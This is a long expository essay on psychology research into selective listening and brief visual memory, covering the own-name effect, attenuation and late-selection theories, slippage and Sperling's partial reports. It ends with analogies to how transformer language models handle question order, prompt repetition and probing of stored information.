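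The working-memory result seems to favour the view that attention wanders. Conway and colleagues argued that low scorers notice their names because they lack the resources to suppress the ignored message. If every brain identified the name automatically, it would not be clear why this ability matters. In a later experiment, Colflesh and Conway told people to listen for their names in the second message, and low scorers noticed them less often than high scorers. High scorers therefore seem better at doing what the task requires, whether that is ignoring a voice or monitoring it.

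It remains unclear how solid the original difference is. More of Röer and Cowan's low scorers noticed their names, but the evidence for a real difference was neutral. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, were at most 1.02, and a value of 1 favours neither. Harvey and Beaman found evidence against any relation between score and noticing. However, they split their participants at the median, which is a weaker comparison than using extreme groups, and their computerised test asked people to recognise letters instead of recalling words. Even Röer and Cowan's low scorers averaged 47 per cent on that test, above the 41 per cent for Conway's high scorers on the older one.

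The drinkers did not notice their names more often than sober participants, even though alcohol makes people's minds wander more. This suggests that mind wandering is not the main reason people notice their names, but alcohol may also narrow attention to the main task, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

Together, the timing of the errors and the gap between the two names make it likely that people process something about their own name before their attention moves. How easily this happens may still depend on how hard they are concentrating on the other ear.

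### Treisman's attenuation theory

Anne Treisman found evidence that words other than names can also get through from the ignored message. In *Contextual Cues in Selective Listening* (1960), she played a different passage to each ear and had people shadow one ear. Partway through, the passages switched ears. Suppose the right ear hears "she poured the milk into the" and then "bridge was closed for repairs", while the left ear hears "after the flood, the old" and then "jug on the kitchen table". A person shadowing the right ear should say "into the bridge", but Treisman's listeners occasionally said the equivalent of "into the jug". They followed the passage into the wrong ear for no more than one or two words after the switch. They were more likely to do this when each word in the passage was easier to predict from the words before it.

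If the listener said "jug" because it was in the left ear, he must have identified it there. But he may have guessed it. More predictable words are easier to guess, so the effect of predictability fits guessing as well as hearing. Guessing is a less convincing explanation when a listener repeated two correct words in a row.

Treisman suggested that the filter raises the thresholds for signals from the ignored source instead of shutting them out. She developed this into a theory in which the filter attenuates, or turns down, the ignored message. Each word in the listener's mental dictionary has a threshold, the signal strength needed to recognise it. Important words, such as one's own name, have permanently low thresholds. Context briefly lowers a word's threshold, as "poured the milk into the" does for "jug".

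Suppose, using invented numbers, that words in the attended ear arrive with a strength of 10, the filter reduces those in the ignored ear to a fifth of that, and the listener needs a strength of 5 to recognise an ordinary word. He easily recognises words in the attended ear but misses ordinary words in the ignored ear, which arrive at 2. If his own name needs only 1.5, he recognises it even in the ignored ear. If the preceding words briefly lower the threshold for "jug" from 5 to 1.8, he recognises that too. The next word belongs to a passage he is no longer following, so its threshold soon returns to normal, and he goes back to the correct ear.

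The theory also explains why Cherry's listeners noticed a woman's voice but not German. The brain analyses speech in stages, first physical features such as pitch, then syllables, words, grammar and meaning. A weak signal is enough for the early stages but usually not for the later ones.

In 1964 Treisman repeated Cherry's test with the same message in both ears, but separated the cases by which copy came first. When the ignored copy came first, listeners noticed the repetition only if the gap was no longer than about 1.4 seconds. When the attended copy came first, the gap could be as long as 5 seconds. An ignored word therefore leaves a much shorter-lived trace than an attended one, as expected if the brain had mostly failed to identify it. Yet some bilingual listeners noticed that an ignored French message was a translation of the English one they were shadowing, which they could not have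 done by matching sounds.

Attenuation is the closest human counterpart of a small but non-zero attention weight. Both reduce an input without removing it, so the input can still decide the outcome if the system responds strongly to it. People respond strongly to their own name because it has a low threshold, and a token with a small weight can still have a large effect if its value vector is large. To tell whether an input mattered, one needs to know both how much the system reduced it and how strongly the system responds to what is left.

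### Deutsch and Deutsch's late selection

J. Anthony Deutsch and Diana Deutsch went further and proposed that selection happens only after every message has been fully analyzed. They argued that deciding which messages to reject often requires knowing their content. They cited a 1954 study in which an unwanted message interfered more with the wanted one when the two had similar content. A filter that could detect such similarities would have to be about as complex as the system it was meant to protect.

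In their theory, the brain weights each thing it can recognise by importance, which depends on past learning and current needs. Items that the brain has grouped together all take the highest weighting in the group. This could explain why Moray's listeners heard the instruction that followed their name, since the words of the instruction would share the name's weighting.

The brain then has to find the most important signal present. Comparing every pair quickly becomes impractical, because 10 signals make 45 pairs but 1,000 make 499,500. Deutsch and Deutsch proposed a shortcut, which they illustrated with a group of boys standing under a horizontal board that moves freely up and down. The board rests on the tallest boy's head, so he knows at once that he is the tallest without anyone measuring the others. If he leaves, the board sinks to the next tallest, and if a taller boy arrives, he pushes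 it up. In the theory, height stands for importance, and only the signal that touches the board goes on to affect action, memory and awareness.

A signal must also be important enough for the person's current level of arousal. Someone who is awake could respond to almost any signal and attends to the most important one, while a sleeping person responds only to very important signals, such as their own name or, for a mother, her baby's crying. An important message also raises arousal for a while, so weaker messages that arrive just after it can get attention they otherwise wouldn't.

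The theory predicts that the words that distract people most should also be the easiest to hear when people are listening for them. Howarth and Ellis found in 1961 that people can make out their own name through noise more easily than other names. They compared this advantage with Moray's results and with an experiment on sleepers, found that the three agreed well, and concluded that the same mechanism recognises the name in all three situations. This is some evidence against a filter that needs its own separate means of recognising names, but it does not favour late selection over attenuation, because a permanently low threshold for the name would also help people recognise it in noise and in sleep.

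Some physiological evidence seemed to support an early filter. When cats saw or smelled something distracting, the first relay in the brain after the ear responded less to clicks. Deutsch and Deutsch pointed to newer experiments suggesting that small muscles in the middle ear were responsible. These muscles reduced the sound by less than 5 decibels. After researchers cut them, responses in the cortex still changed with attention. That is compatible with late selection, because the changes could reflect action and memory rather than the analysis of the sound.

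### What the theories predict for the name

Under the original filter model, people should notice their name only if the filter happens to be switching to that ear at the time. The model therefore explains well why some people miss their name, but it has difficulty explaining why others notice it, and especially why listeners notice their own name much more often than a stranger's.

Attenuation theory predicts that some people will notice the name and that their shadowing will falter when it arrives. It also fits the finding that people fail to notice unexpected words, which have neither a permanently low threshold nor any help from context. People who concentrate better may weaken the ignored message more, which would explain why Conway's high scorers noticed their names less often. But Harvey and Beaman object that the theory does not explain why most of Wood and Cowan's listeners missed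 their names. A defender could always reply that the weakened name fell just short of these listeners' thresholds. But nobody has measured either the weakening or the threshold separately, so this reply would fit a rate of 3 per cent as well as one of 58 per cent.

Late selection predicts the same errors after the name, and it can treat unexpected words as fully understood but unimportant. It has more trouble explaining why some people miss their name. According to the theory, their brains have fully identified the name, and the name is important enough to wake a sleeper. Yet they attend to a list of unconnected one-syllable words in a monotone instead. A defender can reasonably reply that the experimenter's instructions have made those words very important for the moment, but the theory can't predict whether the name or the list will be more important to a given listener.

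Some of the people who didn't report their name may have noticed it and forgotten it before anyone asked. If so, their shadowing should have faltered too, but in Röer and Cowan's experiment the people who reported their name made more errors around it than those who didn't. Most of those who didn't report it probably never became aware of it. The theories disagree about how far their brains processed the name. On Broadbent's account the brain never identified it, on Treisman's it usually processed it only partly, and on Deutsch and Deutsch's it understood it fully. Asking people what they heard can't decide between these accounts, because under all three a listener could say he heard nothing.

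## Do ignored words affect people who do not notice them?

Cherry and Moray studied ignored speech mainly by asking listeners what they remembered of it. But a word that listeners forgot or never noticed could still have affected them, for example by making their palms sweat or changing how they later spelled another word. From the 1970s, researchers looked for such effects.

What people report also depends on practice. Philip Beaman (2021), in the review *Auditory attention*, cites a 1974 experiment by Underwood in which untrained listeners detected 8 per cent of the digits in the ear they were not shadowing, while Moray, a practised shadower, detected 67 per cent. The untrained listeners' low score is therefore not a fixed limit on what people can take in from that ear.

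### Words paired with electric shocks

In 1972, R. S. Corteen and Barrie Wood paired the names of certain cities with electric shocks. The participants then repeated aloud a message played in one ear while those names occasionally played in the other. Sweat makes skin conduct electricity slightly better, so a rise in conductance can reveal a reaction that a person never mentions. The names that had been paired with shocks raised conductance. Other city names, never paired with shocks, also produced more reactions than ordinary nouns, so the listeners seem to have reacted to the names' meaning and not only their sound.

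*Personality and Selective Attention* (Nielsen and Sarason, 1980) lists two further experiments with the same outcome, by Corteen and Dunn (1974) and by von Wright, Anderson and Stenman (1975). In all three experiments, the listeners did not recognise or remember the words afterwards. The 1975 experiment used the Finnish word for "suitable", which is not alarming in itself, so the reaction must have come from the earlier shocks.

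Wood, Corteen's co-author, repeated the method with colour names and 90 students, who shadowed five minutes of prose. In *Effect of pitch distinctions and lateral asymmetry in autonomic responding* (1973), Wood reported that the students shadowed no worse at the moments when their skin responded, which suggests that their attention had not moved. The responses were stronger when the colour names were played to the left ear. But Wardlaw and Kroll (1976) failed to replicate Corteen and Wood's result.

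### Did attention slip?

In these experiments, as in the own-name tests, participants' attention may have strayed to the words they were meant to ignore. Beaman points out that a few such shifts would be enough to produce the result.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 per cent of ordinary words in the ignored ear happen to coincide with a skin response. Suppose also that the listener's attention slips to that ear for 10 out of 100 names previously paired with shock, and that he responds to all 10. He responds to the other 90 at the ordinary rate, which adds 9 responses. The experimenter then counts 19 responses per 100 of these names and 10 per 100 ordinary words, although only the names the listener attended to raised the rate. His attention slips just as often during the ordinary words, but those don't alarm him. By the end of the passage he may have forgotten the 10 names, in which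 case a memory test would not reveal the slips.

In *Electrodermal responses to attended and nonattended significant stimuli during dichotic listening*, Schell and Dawson (1982) tested 60 students and checked each trial for independent signs that attention had shifted to words previously paired with shock. Averaged over all trials, these words produced skin responses, as in the earlier experiments. The responses occurred only on trials with signs of a shift when the words came to the right ear, but also on trials without such signs when the words came to the left ear.

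The left ear connects more strongly to the right half of the brain, whereas in most people the left half does most of the speech analysis. Perhaps the right half can recognise a few words with unpleasant associations while the left half is being used for shadowing. That would also fit the stronger left-ear responses in Wood's experiment. The left-ear trials are the best evidence from this line of work that a word can have an effect without attention, but Schell and Dawson would have missed a shift of attention that was too brief to leave any sign.

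Shadowing errors are the usual sign that ignored words affect a listener. In Nielsen and Sarason's experiment, students shadowed a man's voice while a woman's voice read other words into the other ear. For one group, her words included 25 sexually explicit ones. Students with high anxiety scores heard these words and had difficulty shadowing, while students with low scores had no such difficulty. In this experiment, interference with shadowing went together with noticing the words.

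Lachter, Forster and Ruthruff (2004), in *Forty-five years after Broadbent (1958)*, extended the objection to all the evidence that had led psychologists to give up Broadbent's filter. They found strong reasons to doubt that the supposedly unattended items in those studies had been unattended. Participants' attention may have shifted to them briefly, which is known as slippage.

They then ran five experiments designed to prevent slippage. They used printed words because an experimenter can control more precisely when a printed word appears and disappears. People had to decide quickly whether a string of letters, the target, was a word. Another, irrelevant word appeared elsewhere on the screen and sometimes matched the target. If people had identified the irrelevant word, they should have recognised a matching target faster, an effect called priming.

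Cues drew attention to the target's position, and a mask covered the irrelevant word after 55 milliseconds, before attention had time to reach it. The irrelevant word produced no priming. The same brief words had a strong effect when people were attending to their position, so 55 milliseconds was long enough to read them. Lachter and colleagues concluded that an updated version of Broadbent's theory was still viable.

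That control makes the missing priming hard to dismiss, but the paper's subtitle, "no identification without attention", is probably too strong. In a later experiment with similar precautions, 96 people named the colour of a bar while a word such as "sky" or "cherry" appeared briefly above or below it. They took about 4 milliseconds longer when the word suggested a different colour. A few letters of "cherry" do not suggest red, so people must have processed the whole word to some extent. The experiment used the same eight words and four colours repeatedly, which may have made the words unusually easy to recognise. Four milliseconds is also a very small delay in a response that takes more than half a second.

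It is also uncertain how far results from a screen apply to listening. A spoken word usually lasts several tenths of a second, so covering it up after 55 milliseconds would remove most of it.

### Shadowing at double speed

With speech, an experimenter can instead make the attended message so demanding that the listener has little time to attend to anything else. The clearest result from this method came from a spelling test. In *Memory for unattended events*, Eich (1984) had people repeat aloud a message played to one ear while word pairs such as "taxi" and "fare" played in the other. "Fare" sounds the same as the more common word "fair". When people later had to spell such words, they chose the rarer spelling more often for words played to the ignored ear than for new words, yet they could not pick out the old words in a recognition test. Since only "taxi" distinguishes "fare" from "fair",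 the listeners had apparently connected "taxi" with "fare".

Eich had presented the material at 85 words a minute, a slow rate for speech. In 1997, Wood, Stadler and Cowan repeated the experiment at that rate and at 170 words a minute. *The Fate of the Unattended Revisited* (Richardson, McCulloch and colleagues, 2022) reports that the spelling effect appeared again at 85 words a minute but not at 170. The simplest explanation is that Eich's listeners had attended to the other ear during the gaps that slow speech leaves.

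Richardson and colleagues are not convinced by this. They report that people had some conscious memory of the ignored words at the faster rate, which is surprising if shadowing had left them no attention to spare. Wood, Stadler and Cowan attributed this memory to the words being repeated more often in the faster recording. Richardson and colleagues also suggest that doubling the speed could have weakened the connection between "taxi" and "fare" for reasons unrelated to attention.

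In their own experiment, people memorised series of items on a screen while ignoring speech. The speech contained either a homophone together with words related to its rarer meaning, or only the related words. In control conditions, people heard the same recordings backwards or worked in silence. The meaningful speech made people more likely to choose the rarer spelling later, even if the homophone had never been played. Most did not report being aware of this, and the meaning of the speech did not noticeably affect their memory for the items on the screen.

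This is good evidence that speech can affect people through its meaning without their realising it, but weaker evidence that it can do so without attention. Richardson and colleagues chose a visual task partly because people doing it do not have to separate two voices, so they may have less reason to switch to the speech. But memorising items on a screen does not occupy people's hearing, and someone could listen for a moment without forgetting an item.

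### Brain responses to ignored phrases

Brain recordings let researchers follow the processing of ignored sounds as it happens. *Processing of the unattended message during selective dichotic listening* (Näätänen, 1986) describes a response called the mismatch negativity, which occurs when one tone differs in pitch or loudness from an otherwise identical series. The response is similar in the attended and the ignored ear, even for differences that people can barely hear. Näätänen concluded that the brain fully processes the physical features of ignored sounds. At that time, no recordings showed whether the brain also processed the meaning of ignored speech.

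In *Linguistic processing of task-irrelevant speech at a cocktail party*, Har-shai Yahav and Zion Golumbic (2021) examined whether the brain groups ignored syllables into phrases, a step between processing sound and processing meaning. They analysed recordings from 29 Hebrew speakers, made by magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces. Participants followed stories of about 45 seconds in one ear and answered four questions after each. In the other ear, a man's voice, which they were meant to ignore, spoke exactly four syllables a second.

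In one condition the syllables came in random order. In the other, every two syllables formed a word, every two words a phrase, and every two phrases a sentence, such as the Hebrew for "Small puppies want a hug". There were two words and one phrase every second, and one sentence every two seconds. The researchers had recorded each syllable separately and evened out the pitch, so no pause or change of tone marked the start of a phrase. If the brain registered only the syllables, its activity should follow a rhythm of four beats a second. A rhythm of one beat a second would mean it had grouped the syllables into phrases.

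To detect these rhythms, Har-shai Yahav and Zion Golumbic cut the recordings into eight-second pieces that all began at the start of a sentence. They checked whether the brain activity at each frequency was at the same point of its cycle in every piece. Both kinds of speech produced a strong rhythm at four beats a second in the hearing areas. Only the speech with real sentences also produced a rhythm at one beat a second, mainly in frontal and parietal areas of the left half of the brain.

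The difference between the two conditions at the phrase rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The recordings also showed no rhythm at the rate of words or sentences, which is puzzling because a listener would normally need to identify words before grouping them into phrases. Unlike people who overhear a stranger's conversation at a party, the participants had also practised. They repeated sentences of this kind aloud before the experiment until they had got five right, because such evenly spaced syllables are hard to recognise as Hebrew at first.

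If the result is sound, it shows that the participants' brains combined information from several ignored syllables, because catching one word by chance would not be enough to produce it. But it does not show that attention stayed on the story. Har-shai Yahav and Zion Golumbic say that participants could have shifted their attention to the other ear, either in time with the phrases or irregularly but often enough to work out the rest from memory, so they call the speech "task-irrelevant" rather than "unattended".

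Tracking phrases is also different from understanding or using them, since a brain can mark the boundary of a phrase without working out what the phrase implies. People answered the questions about the stories equally well whether the other ear received sentences or random syllables, and those with a stronger phrase rhythm did no worse than the others. The one sign of an effect on the attended message was that a left frontal area responded more strongly to the story when the other ear received real sentences. The researchers interpret this as competition between the two messages for language processing.

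An earlier experiment with a similar design found no rhythm at the rate of words, phrases or sentences in the ignored speech. Its participants had to follow artificially sped-up speech, whereas Har-shai Yahav and Zion Golumbic used stories at natural speed. As with Eich's spelling effect, the evidence that people processed the ignored message disappeared when the attended message was faster.

### Lavie's load theory

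In the mid-1990s, Nilli Lavie proposed load theory to explain this pattern, partly in work with Yehoshua Tsal. According to the theory, people process what is relevant first, and any remaining perceptual capacity goes automatically to everything else. Selection therefore looks late when an easy task leaves enough capacity to identify irrelevant words, and early when a demanding task uses that capacity up. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes this as a bottleneck that moves with the demands of the task.

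Load theory can also account for an experiment that is a problem for late selection. In 1967, Treisman and Geffen had people shadow one message and tap whenever they heard a target word in either ear. People detected 87 per cent of the targets in the shadowed message but only 8 per cent in the other. The rates should be roughly equal if the brain fully analyses both messages, as late selection assumes. Load theory predicts a gap because shadowing is demanding.

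The clearest demonstrations come from vision, where an experimenter can increase the load by adding items to the screen. In *Attention and the Processing of Emotional Words and Names*, Harris and Pashler showed people two digits with a word between them and asked them to judge whether both digits were odd or both even. When the word was unexpectedly the person's own name, the average response took 1,823 milliseconds, compared with 1,203 on the trials before it. In a later version, the name appeared with five other words, and the delay disappeared. It returned when grey rectangles replaced the five words. Reading the other words had apparently used up the capacity people needed to recognise their names.

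Harris and Pashler regard this as support for early selection with limited capacity, but they acknowledge that late selection could explain it too, if the brain identifies all six words and then needs time to sort through them before the name can have any effect. They object that this kind of explanation could fit any experimental result.

Load theory has a similar weakness when applied to hearing, where the debate began. Beaman points out that auditory load is harder to define than visual load. Words on a screen can be counted, but the brain groups sounds into streams, so it is unclear whether a second voice adds one item or every word it speaks. Without a separate measure of load, a researcher may call a task demanding because people failed to process the ignored words, and then use the high load to explain that failure.

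Another difficulty is that load theory and the slippage argument make the same prediction about speed, so the disappearance of Eich's effect at the faster speed cannot show which is right. At 85 words a minute, the listener may have spare capacity that automatically goes to the ignored ear, or spare moments in which his attention moves there, and at 170 he has less of both.

Separate evidence from brain imaging rules out strict late selection, the idea that selection happens only at the end of processing. The Stanford entry describes a 2002 experiment by O'Connor and colleagues in which attention changed activity in the lateral geniculate nuclei, which relay signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Attention can therefore affect processing long before the brain has worked out what something means, though the brain may still process the meaning of some unattended words.

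### Measuring attention separately

To show that someone used unattended input, researchers have to measure attention, or hold it in place, by some means that does not depend on the effect they are looking for. Otherwise, finding more effects of ignored words will not settle the dispute, because a critic can always suggest that attention slipped. That argument is circular if the effect is the only evidence for the slip, but an experimenter has no better grounds for assuming that attention stayed in place just because the listener was told to ignore one ear or later remembered nothing. Schell and Dawson tried to measure attention, and Lachter and colleagues tried to hold it in place.

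Psychologists also disagree about which side has the burden of proof. Morton (1986), in *What do you mean by conscious?*, asked why researchers should assume that people need consciousness to process meaning until someone proves otherwise. His theory of word recognition could easily allow for unconscious processing if each word had two thresholds, a lower one for activating its meaning and a higher one for becoming aware of it. That would explain a skin response to a word the listener never noticed. But this explanation concerns awareness, so it doesn't answer the argument that the listener's attention slipped to the word. Attention could move to a word for a fraction of a second without the listener becoming aware of it.

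There is fairly good evidence that words can affect people who do not remember them. The evidence that words can do so without any attention is much weaker, and comes largely from skin responses to words in the left ear and delays of a few milliseconds in naming colours.

Researchers who study transformers can avoid the slippage problem because they can read every attention weight directly. But they still have to test which words the output depended on.

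## Sperling's partial reports

Asking listeners at the end of a passage what they heard in the ignored ear shows only what they still remember. Research on vision had a similar problem. When people see a dozen letters for a fraction of a second, they can name four or five, but they insist that they saw more and forgot the rest while answering. Sperling (1960) tested this claim in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*.

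Sperling tested five observers, four recruited through a student employment service and one from the faculty, for 12 sessions each. They looked at cards with rows of consonants, sometimes mixed with digits. A lamp lit each card for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for a useful eye movement. At first the observers wrote down everything they could, guessing when unsure, and Sperling counted only letters in the correct position.

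When a card held more letters than observers could report, they reported about 4.3 on average, whether it held six, eight or twelve. Individual observers' averages ranged from about 3.8 to 5.2. Lengthening the flash from 15 to 500 milliseconds made no consistent difference. The limit therefore seemed to come from memory rather than viewing time.

### Asking for one row

Sperling compared his solution to a school examination. A few questions are enough to estimate how much a student knows, as long as the student does not learn too early which questions will come up. After the flash, Sperling sounded a high, middle or low tone, which told the observer to write down only the top, middle or bottom row. A row had at most four letters, so the answer fitted within the observer's memory span. The tones came in random order, so the observer could not know during the flash which row to read. Sperling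 then estimated the total:

letters available = average number correct in the cued row × number of rows

When the cards had three rows of four symbols and the tone came at the end of the flash, observers correctly reported about 3.03 of the four symbols in the cued row. Multiplying by the three rows gives an estimate of 9.1 available symbols out of twelve, compared with 4.3 in whole reports of the same cards. Estimates for individual observers ranged from 8.1 to 11.0.

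The multiplication is valid because the tone picks the row at random. An observer who ignored the instructions and read only the top row every time would get four symbols right on a third of the trials and none on the others. His average would be 1.33, and the formula would give 4, the number of symbols he had read. Guessing which tone will come therefore can't produce an estimate of 9.1. Sperling called his estimate a lower bound because people might do better under slightly different conditions.

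Sperling also delayed the tone to measure how quickly the extra letters disappeared. With twelve symbols, observers got 82 per cent of the cued row right if the tone began 50 milliseconds before the flash, but only 38 per cent if it came one second after. Scaled to the whole card, the number of available symbols fell from 9.8 to about 4.6, close to the number people could report without any tone.

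Some observers changed their strategy when the tone came late. One told Sperling that with eight-letter cards he prepared for both rows equally at short delays, but guessed which row the tone would signal once the delay exceeded 0.15 seconds. His errors confirm this. At short delays he made 19 errors in his favoured row and 21 in the other, and at long delays he made 4 and 26. For the larger cards, Sperling told observers not to start reading until they heard the tone, and trained them with tones that came just before the flash, when guessing had no advantage.

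Partial reports might also be more accurate because they are shorter, so less writing interferes with memory. Sperling found some support for this. With eight-letter cards, observers got 90 per cent of the cued row right when they had to write only that row, but 69 per cent when they then had to write the other row too. However, a partial report is equally short whether the tone comes early or late, so its length cannot explain the fall from 82 to 38 per cent.

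Sperling concluded that people briefly keep a visual image of the card and can read from it until it fades. Observers told him the letters still looked readable when a tone sounded 150 milliseconds after the flash. Showing a bright blank field right after the letters also cut accuracy roughly in half, as expected if the letters were stored in a visual form that new light could disturb.

### Asking for letters or digits

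Sperling then used the length of the tone to tell observers whether to report the letters or the digits, instead of which row to report. The cards now had two rows, each with two letters and two digits, so observers still had to report four symbols out of eight. The estimate of available symbols was only 0.2 higher than in whole reports. Telling observers well before the flash which kind to report did not help either.

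This result fits selection by physical features, as in Broadbent's filter model. If the brief image contains shapes that the brain has not yet identified, an observer can find the top row without knowing what is in it. To find the digits, the observer must first identify each symbol at least roughly, which uses time and memory on symbols that are not needed. Later experimenters found that colour, brightness, size and shape also work as cues.

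In 1980, Philip Merikle challenged this account. He showed people four letters and four digits in a circle and found that they did better when they had to report only one kind than when they had to report everything. He argued that the brief store might therefore contain information about categories. Chow (1985), in *Iconic store and partial report*, objected that Merikle had given the cue before the display, so people could have selected symbols as they appeared instead of reading them from a store afterwards. Merikle's participants also had only 12 practice trials. In Chow's own experiments, the usual advantage of partial report became reliable only after a full session of about 100 trials.

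Chow then tested six practised people on displays of three letters, three digits and three other symbols, with the tone always after the display. In whole reports they averaged 3.46 items. The estimates from partial reports were:

| Tone told people to report | At once | After 150 ms | After 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One row | 6.29 | 5.93 | 3.35 |
| One category | 4.55 | 4.49 | 3.90 |

The category cue gave an advantage of 1.09 items over whole report at zero delay, which narrowly missed statistical significance in a sample of six. Chow's conclusion that the cue gives no advantage is therefore stronger than the figures allow. The change over time is more informative. The estimate for rows fell by nearly three items within a second, while the estimate for categories fell by only 0.65, so people answering by category seem to have relied mostly on a memory that lasts longer than the image.

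Whether a category cue helps also depends on how many items it picks out. Dixon (1985), in *The category effect in visual detection and partial report*, showed students a row of seven characters for about 17 milliseconds and asked whether a particular character had been among them. The students knew in advance whether it would be a letter or a digit. They recognised a digit much more accurately when the other six characters were letters than when all seven were digits. The benefit was even larger if the character to look for appeared after the row. It disappeared when three of the seven characters belonged to the relevant category.

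This explains why Sperling's observers, who had four relevant symbols to pick out, gained nothing from knowing the category in advance. It also means that people usually, but not always, select by physical features. They can select a single item by category if they have had time to prepare. Broadbent and Gregory had similarly concluded that selecting spoken digits or letters takes extra time. But Dixon's result does not establish that people fully identified the six letters, because a rough analysis of shape may be enough to tell that they are not digits.

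### Did people see letters or only shapes?

Sperling's estimate of nine symbols doesn't show what people see in the rows they don't report. They may identify every letter but forget most of them before they can write them down. Or they may see a grid of letter-like shapes and identify only those in the row the tone cues. Both accounts predict good performance on the cued row, because people can report letters they have already identified or read shapes that are still clear.

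De Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider tested this in *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations* (2009) by putting unexpected false letters in the parts of the display that participants did not have to report. Participants still felt they had seen only real letters. The researchers concluded that people had filled in the letters from partial information and their expectations. This supports the view that the unreported items are incomplete shapes, although participants may have seen the false letters accurately for a moment and lost them while reading the cued row.

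In 2003, Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme found some evidence for a more detailed store. They showed people a group of rectangles, then a blank screen for 1.6 seconds, then the group again, and asked whether one rectangle had changed orientation. People did better if a cue marked the relevant rectangle at any time during the blank interval, but not if the cue came after the second display. People therefore seem to have kept the orientation of many rectangles until the new display replaced them. But orientation is a physical feature, so the result does not show that people would have identified the same number of letters. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues in *Perception and iconic memory* that such experiments differ too much from Sperling's to establish any controversial claim about what people experience.

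The category cues are probably better evidence on whether people identified the extra letters. If Sperling's observers had identified nine symbols on each card, a tone asking for the digits should have helped them nearly as much as a tone asking for the top row. But they may have identified every symbol and still needed effort to pick out four scattered digits. Dixon considers an explanation of this kind, in which the brain categorises all items at once but has difficulty selecting several of them, and Sperling's data cannot rule it out.

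### Where the question goes in a language model's input

A language model's answer, like a whole report in Sperling's experiments, can understate what was available, because it may omit or get wrong something that the model's internal vectors contain. Asking about randomly chosen parts of a text gives a better estimate of what was available, for the same reason that Sperling's tones did.

A transformer's storage works differently. While a text stays in context, every layer keeps each earlier token's keys and values unchanged, whether ten or ten thousand tokens follow. The model may still have more trouble finding relevant information in a long text. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) describes a test in which one relevant Wikipedia page stood at the beginning, middle or end of a series of irrelevant ones. In longer inputs, accuracy declined when the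 relevant page came earlier. The stored vectors were intact, so the difficulty must have arisen in retrieving or using them.

Sperling's observers could hear the tone and then start reading the right row from an image they had not yet fully processed. A decoder, however, has already passed the text through every layer by the time it reaches a question at the end. The question's tokens can use the text's vectors but can't change them, because tokens can't draw on later ones.

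Decoder models did better on multiple-choice reading tests when the passage came before the question, even though putting the question first would let them process the text with the question in view. In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models a passage, a question and four options. The models averaged 69.3 per cent accuracy when the passage came first and 54.5 per cent when it came last, which was about as low as without any passage.

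Order matters because a decoder encodes each token without access to later ones. If the passage comes first, its vectors cannot reflect the question, but the options can draw on the passage. If the question and options come first, the options cannot draw on the passage, and the model has to compare the two at the last position, just before it answers. Ok and Lee tested whether the models had failed to retain the options in that order, but the models could repeat them at least as accurately as when the passage came first. In encoder models, where every token can draw on tokens before and after it, order made almost no difference.

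Encoders and decoders also differ in size and training, so Ok and Lee's direct interventions are more convincing. They took the option vectors from runs where the passage came first and inserted them into runs where the passage came last. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points, about two-fifths of the gap. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

They also did the reverse, putting the passage first and blocking the options from attending to it. Accuracy fell to 42.5 per cent, below the 54.5 per cent for the passage-last order. The block must therefore have lowered accuracy in some other way too, perhaps because training had included no such gap.

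The same problem occurs with images. Vision-language models convert an image into many tokens, and the question can come before or after them. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of five models did worse when the question came first. On one benchmark, which gives credit only when every answer in a related group is right, the paper's main model scored 27.0 per cent with the question before the image and 35.1 per cent with it after.

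Putting the question before the image did change how the model encoded the image. When the question asked whether an adult was chasing a child, image vectors that had corresponded to words such as "boy" and "running" shifted towards "ahead" and "chase". But with the question first, the model made little use of it at the position where it produced the answer. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked that position's attention to the question in every layer, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points with the question last and did not fall with the question first.

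Blocking the answer position's attention to the image had the opposite pattern, with accuracy falling by 9.6 points when the question came first and staying the same when it came last. The model could still have used the image when the question came last, because the question's tokens came after the image and could have drawn information from it that the answer position then got from them. A low attention weight between the answer and the image would therefore be poor evidence that the image did not matter.

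Asking the question both before and after the image recovered most of the loss. Abhinandan and colleagues compare this with research from about fifty years ago on readers, in which asking a question both before and after a passage helped comprehension more than asking it in either place alone.

Repeating an entire prompt has a similar effect, because the tokens of the second copy can draw on everything in the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repetition on seven commercial models in early 2025. It significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. When the task was to give the 25th name in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was right 21 per cent of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97 per cent with two. Adding full stops instead, to make the prompt equally long, did not help.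 *PARTREP* (2026) describes a method that uses less computation by repeating only the tokens it scores as most informative.

The name task resembles Sperling's experiment in that the answers understated what was available. The model had all 50 names in its context after the first copy, but judging by its answers alone, it would have seemed to have lost most of them. Sperling got better answers by asking for less, whereas Leviathan and colleagues got them by letting the model process the list again after it had seen the question.

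These effects are largest when a model has to answer immediately. Writing out reasoning before answering reduced Ok and Lee's gap from 14.7 to 7.5 points, and by 83 per cent for a larger Gemini model. Leviathan and colleagues found little benefit from repetition when models reasoned first, and noted that this reasoning often begins by repeating parts of the prompt. The reasoning comes after the text and the question, so its tokens can draw on both.

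### Available letters and used letters

Sperling's method measures how many letters were available to the observer, not whether the observer used them. When the low tone cued the bottom row, the letters in the top row were just as available. The estimate of 9.1 letters would be the same whether the top-row letters influenced the observer or faded without any effect.

Researchers face the same limit when they look for information inside a language model. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, put words into a sentence that has nothing to do with their spelling: 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence.' They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from the model's vectors, and tested it on words it had not seen in training. In all 16 models, the probe identified a word's first, last and most frequent letter from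 the word's own tokens better than simple clues such as the word's length could predict them. For the last letter, nearly three-quarters of this information was already in the tokens' vectors when they entered the first layer.

The probe could not, however, reliably recover a word's length at the word itself. It could do so at the answer position once the prompt had asked for the length, so the question made the length readable in a form that it had not been before. Putting the question before the word changed the word's vectors no more than an arbitrary change to the preceding words did, whereas the images' vectors shifted when the question came first.

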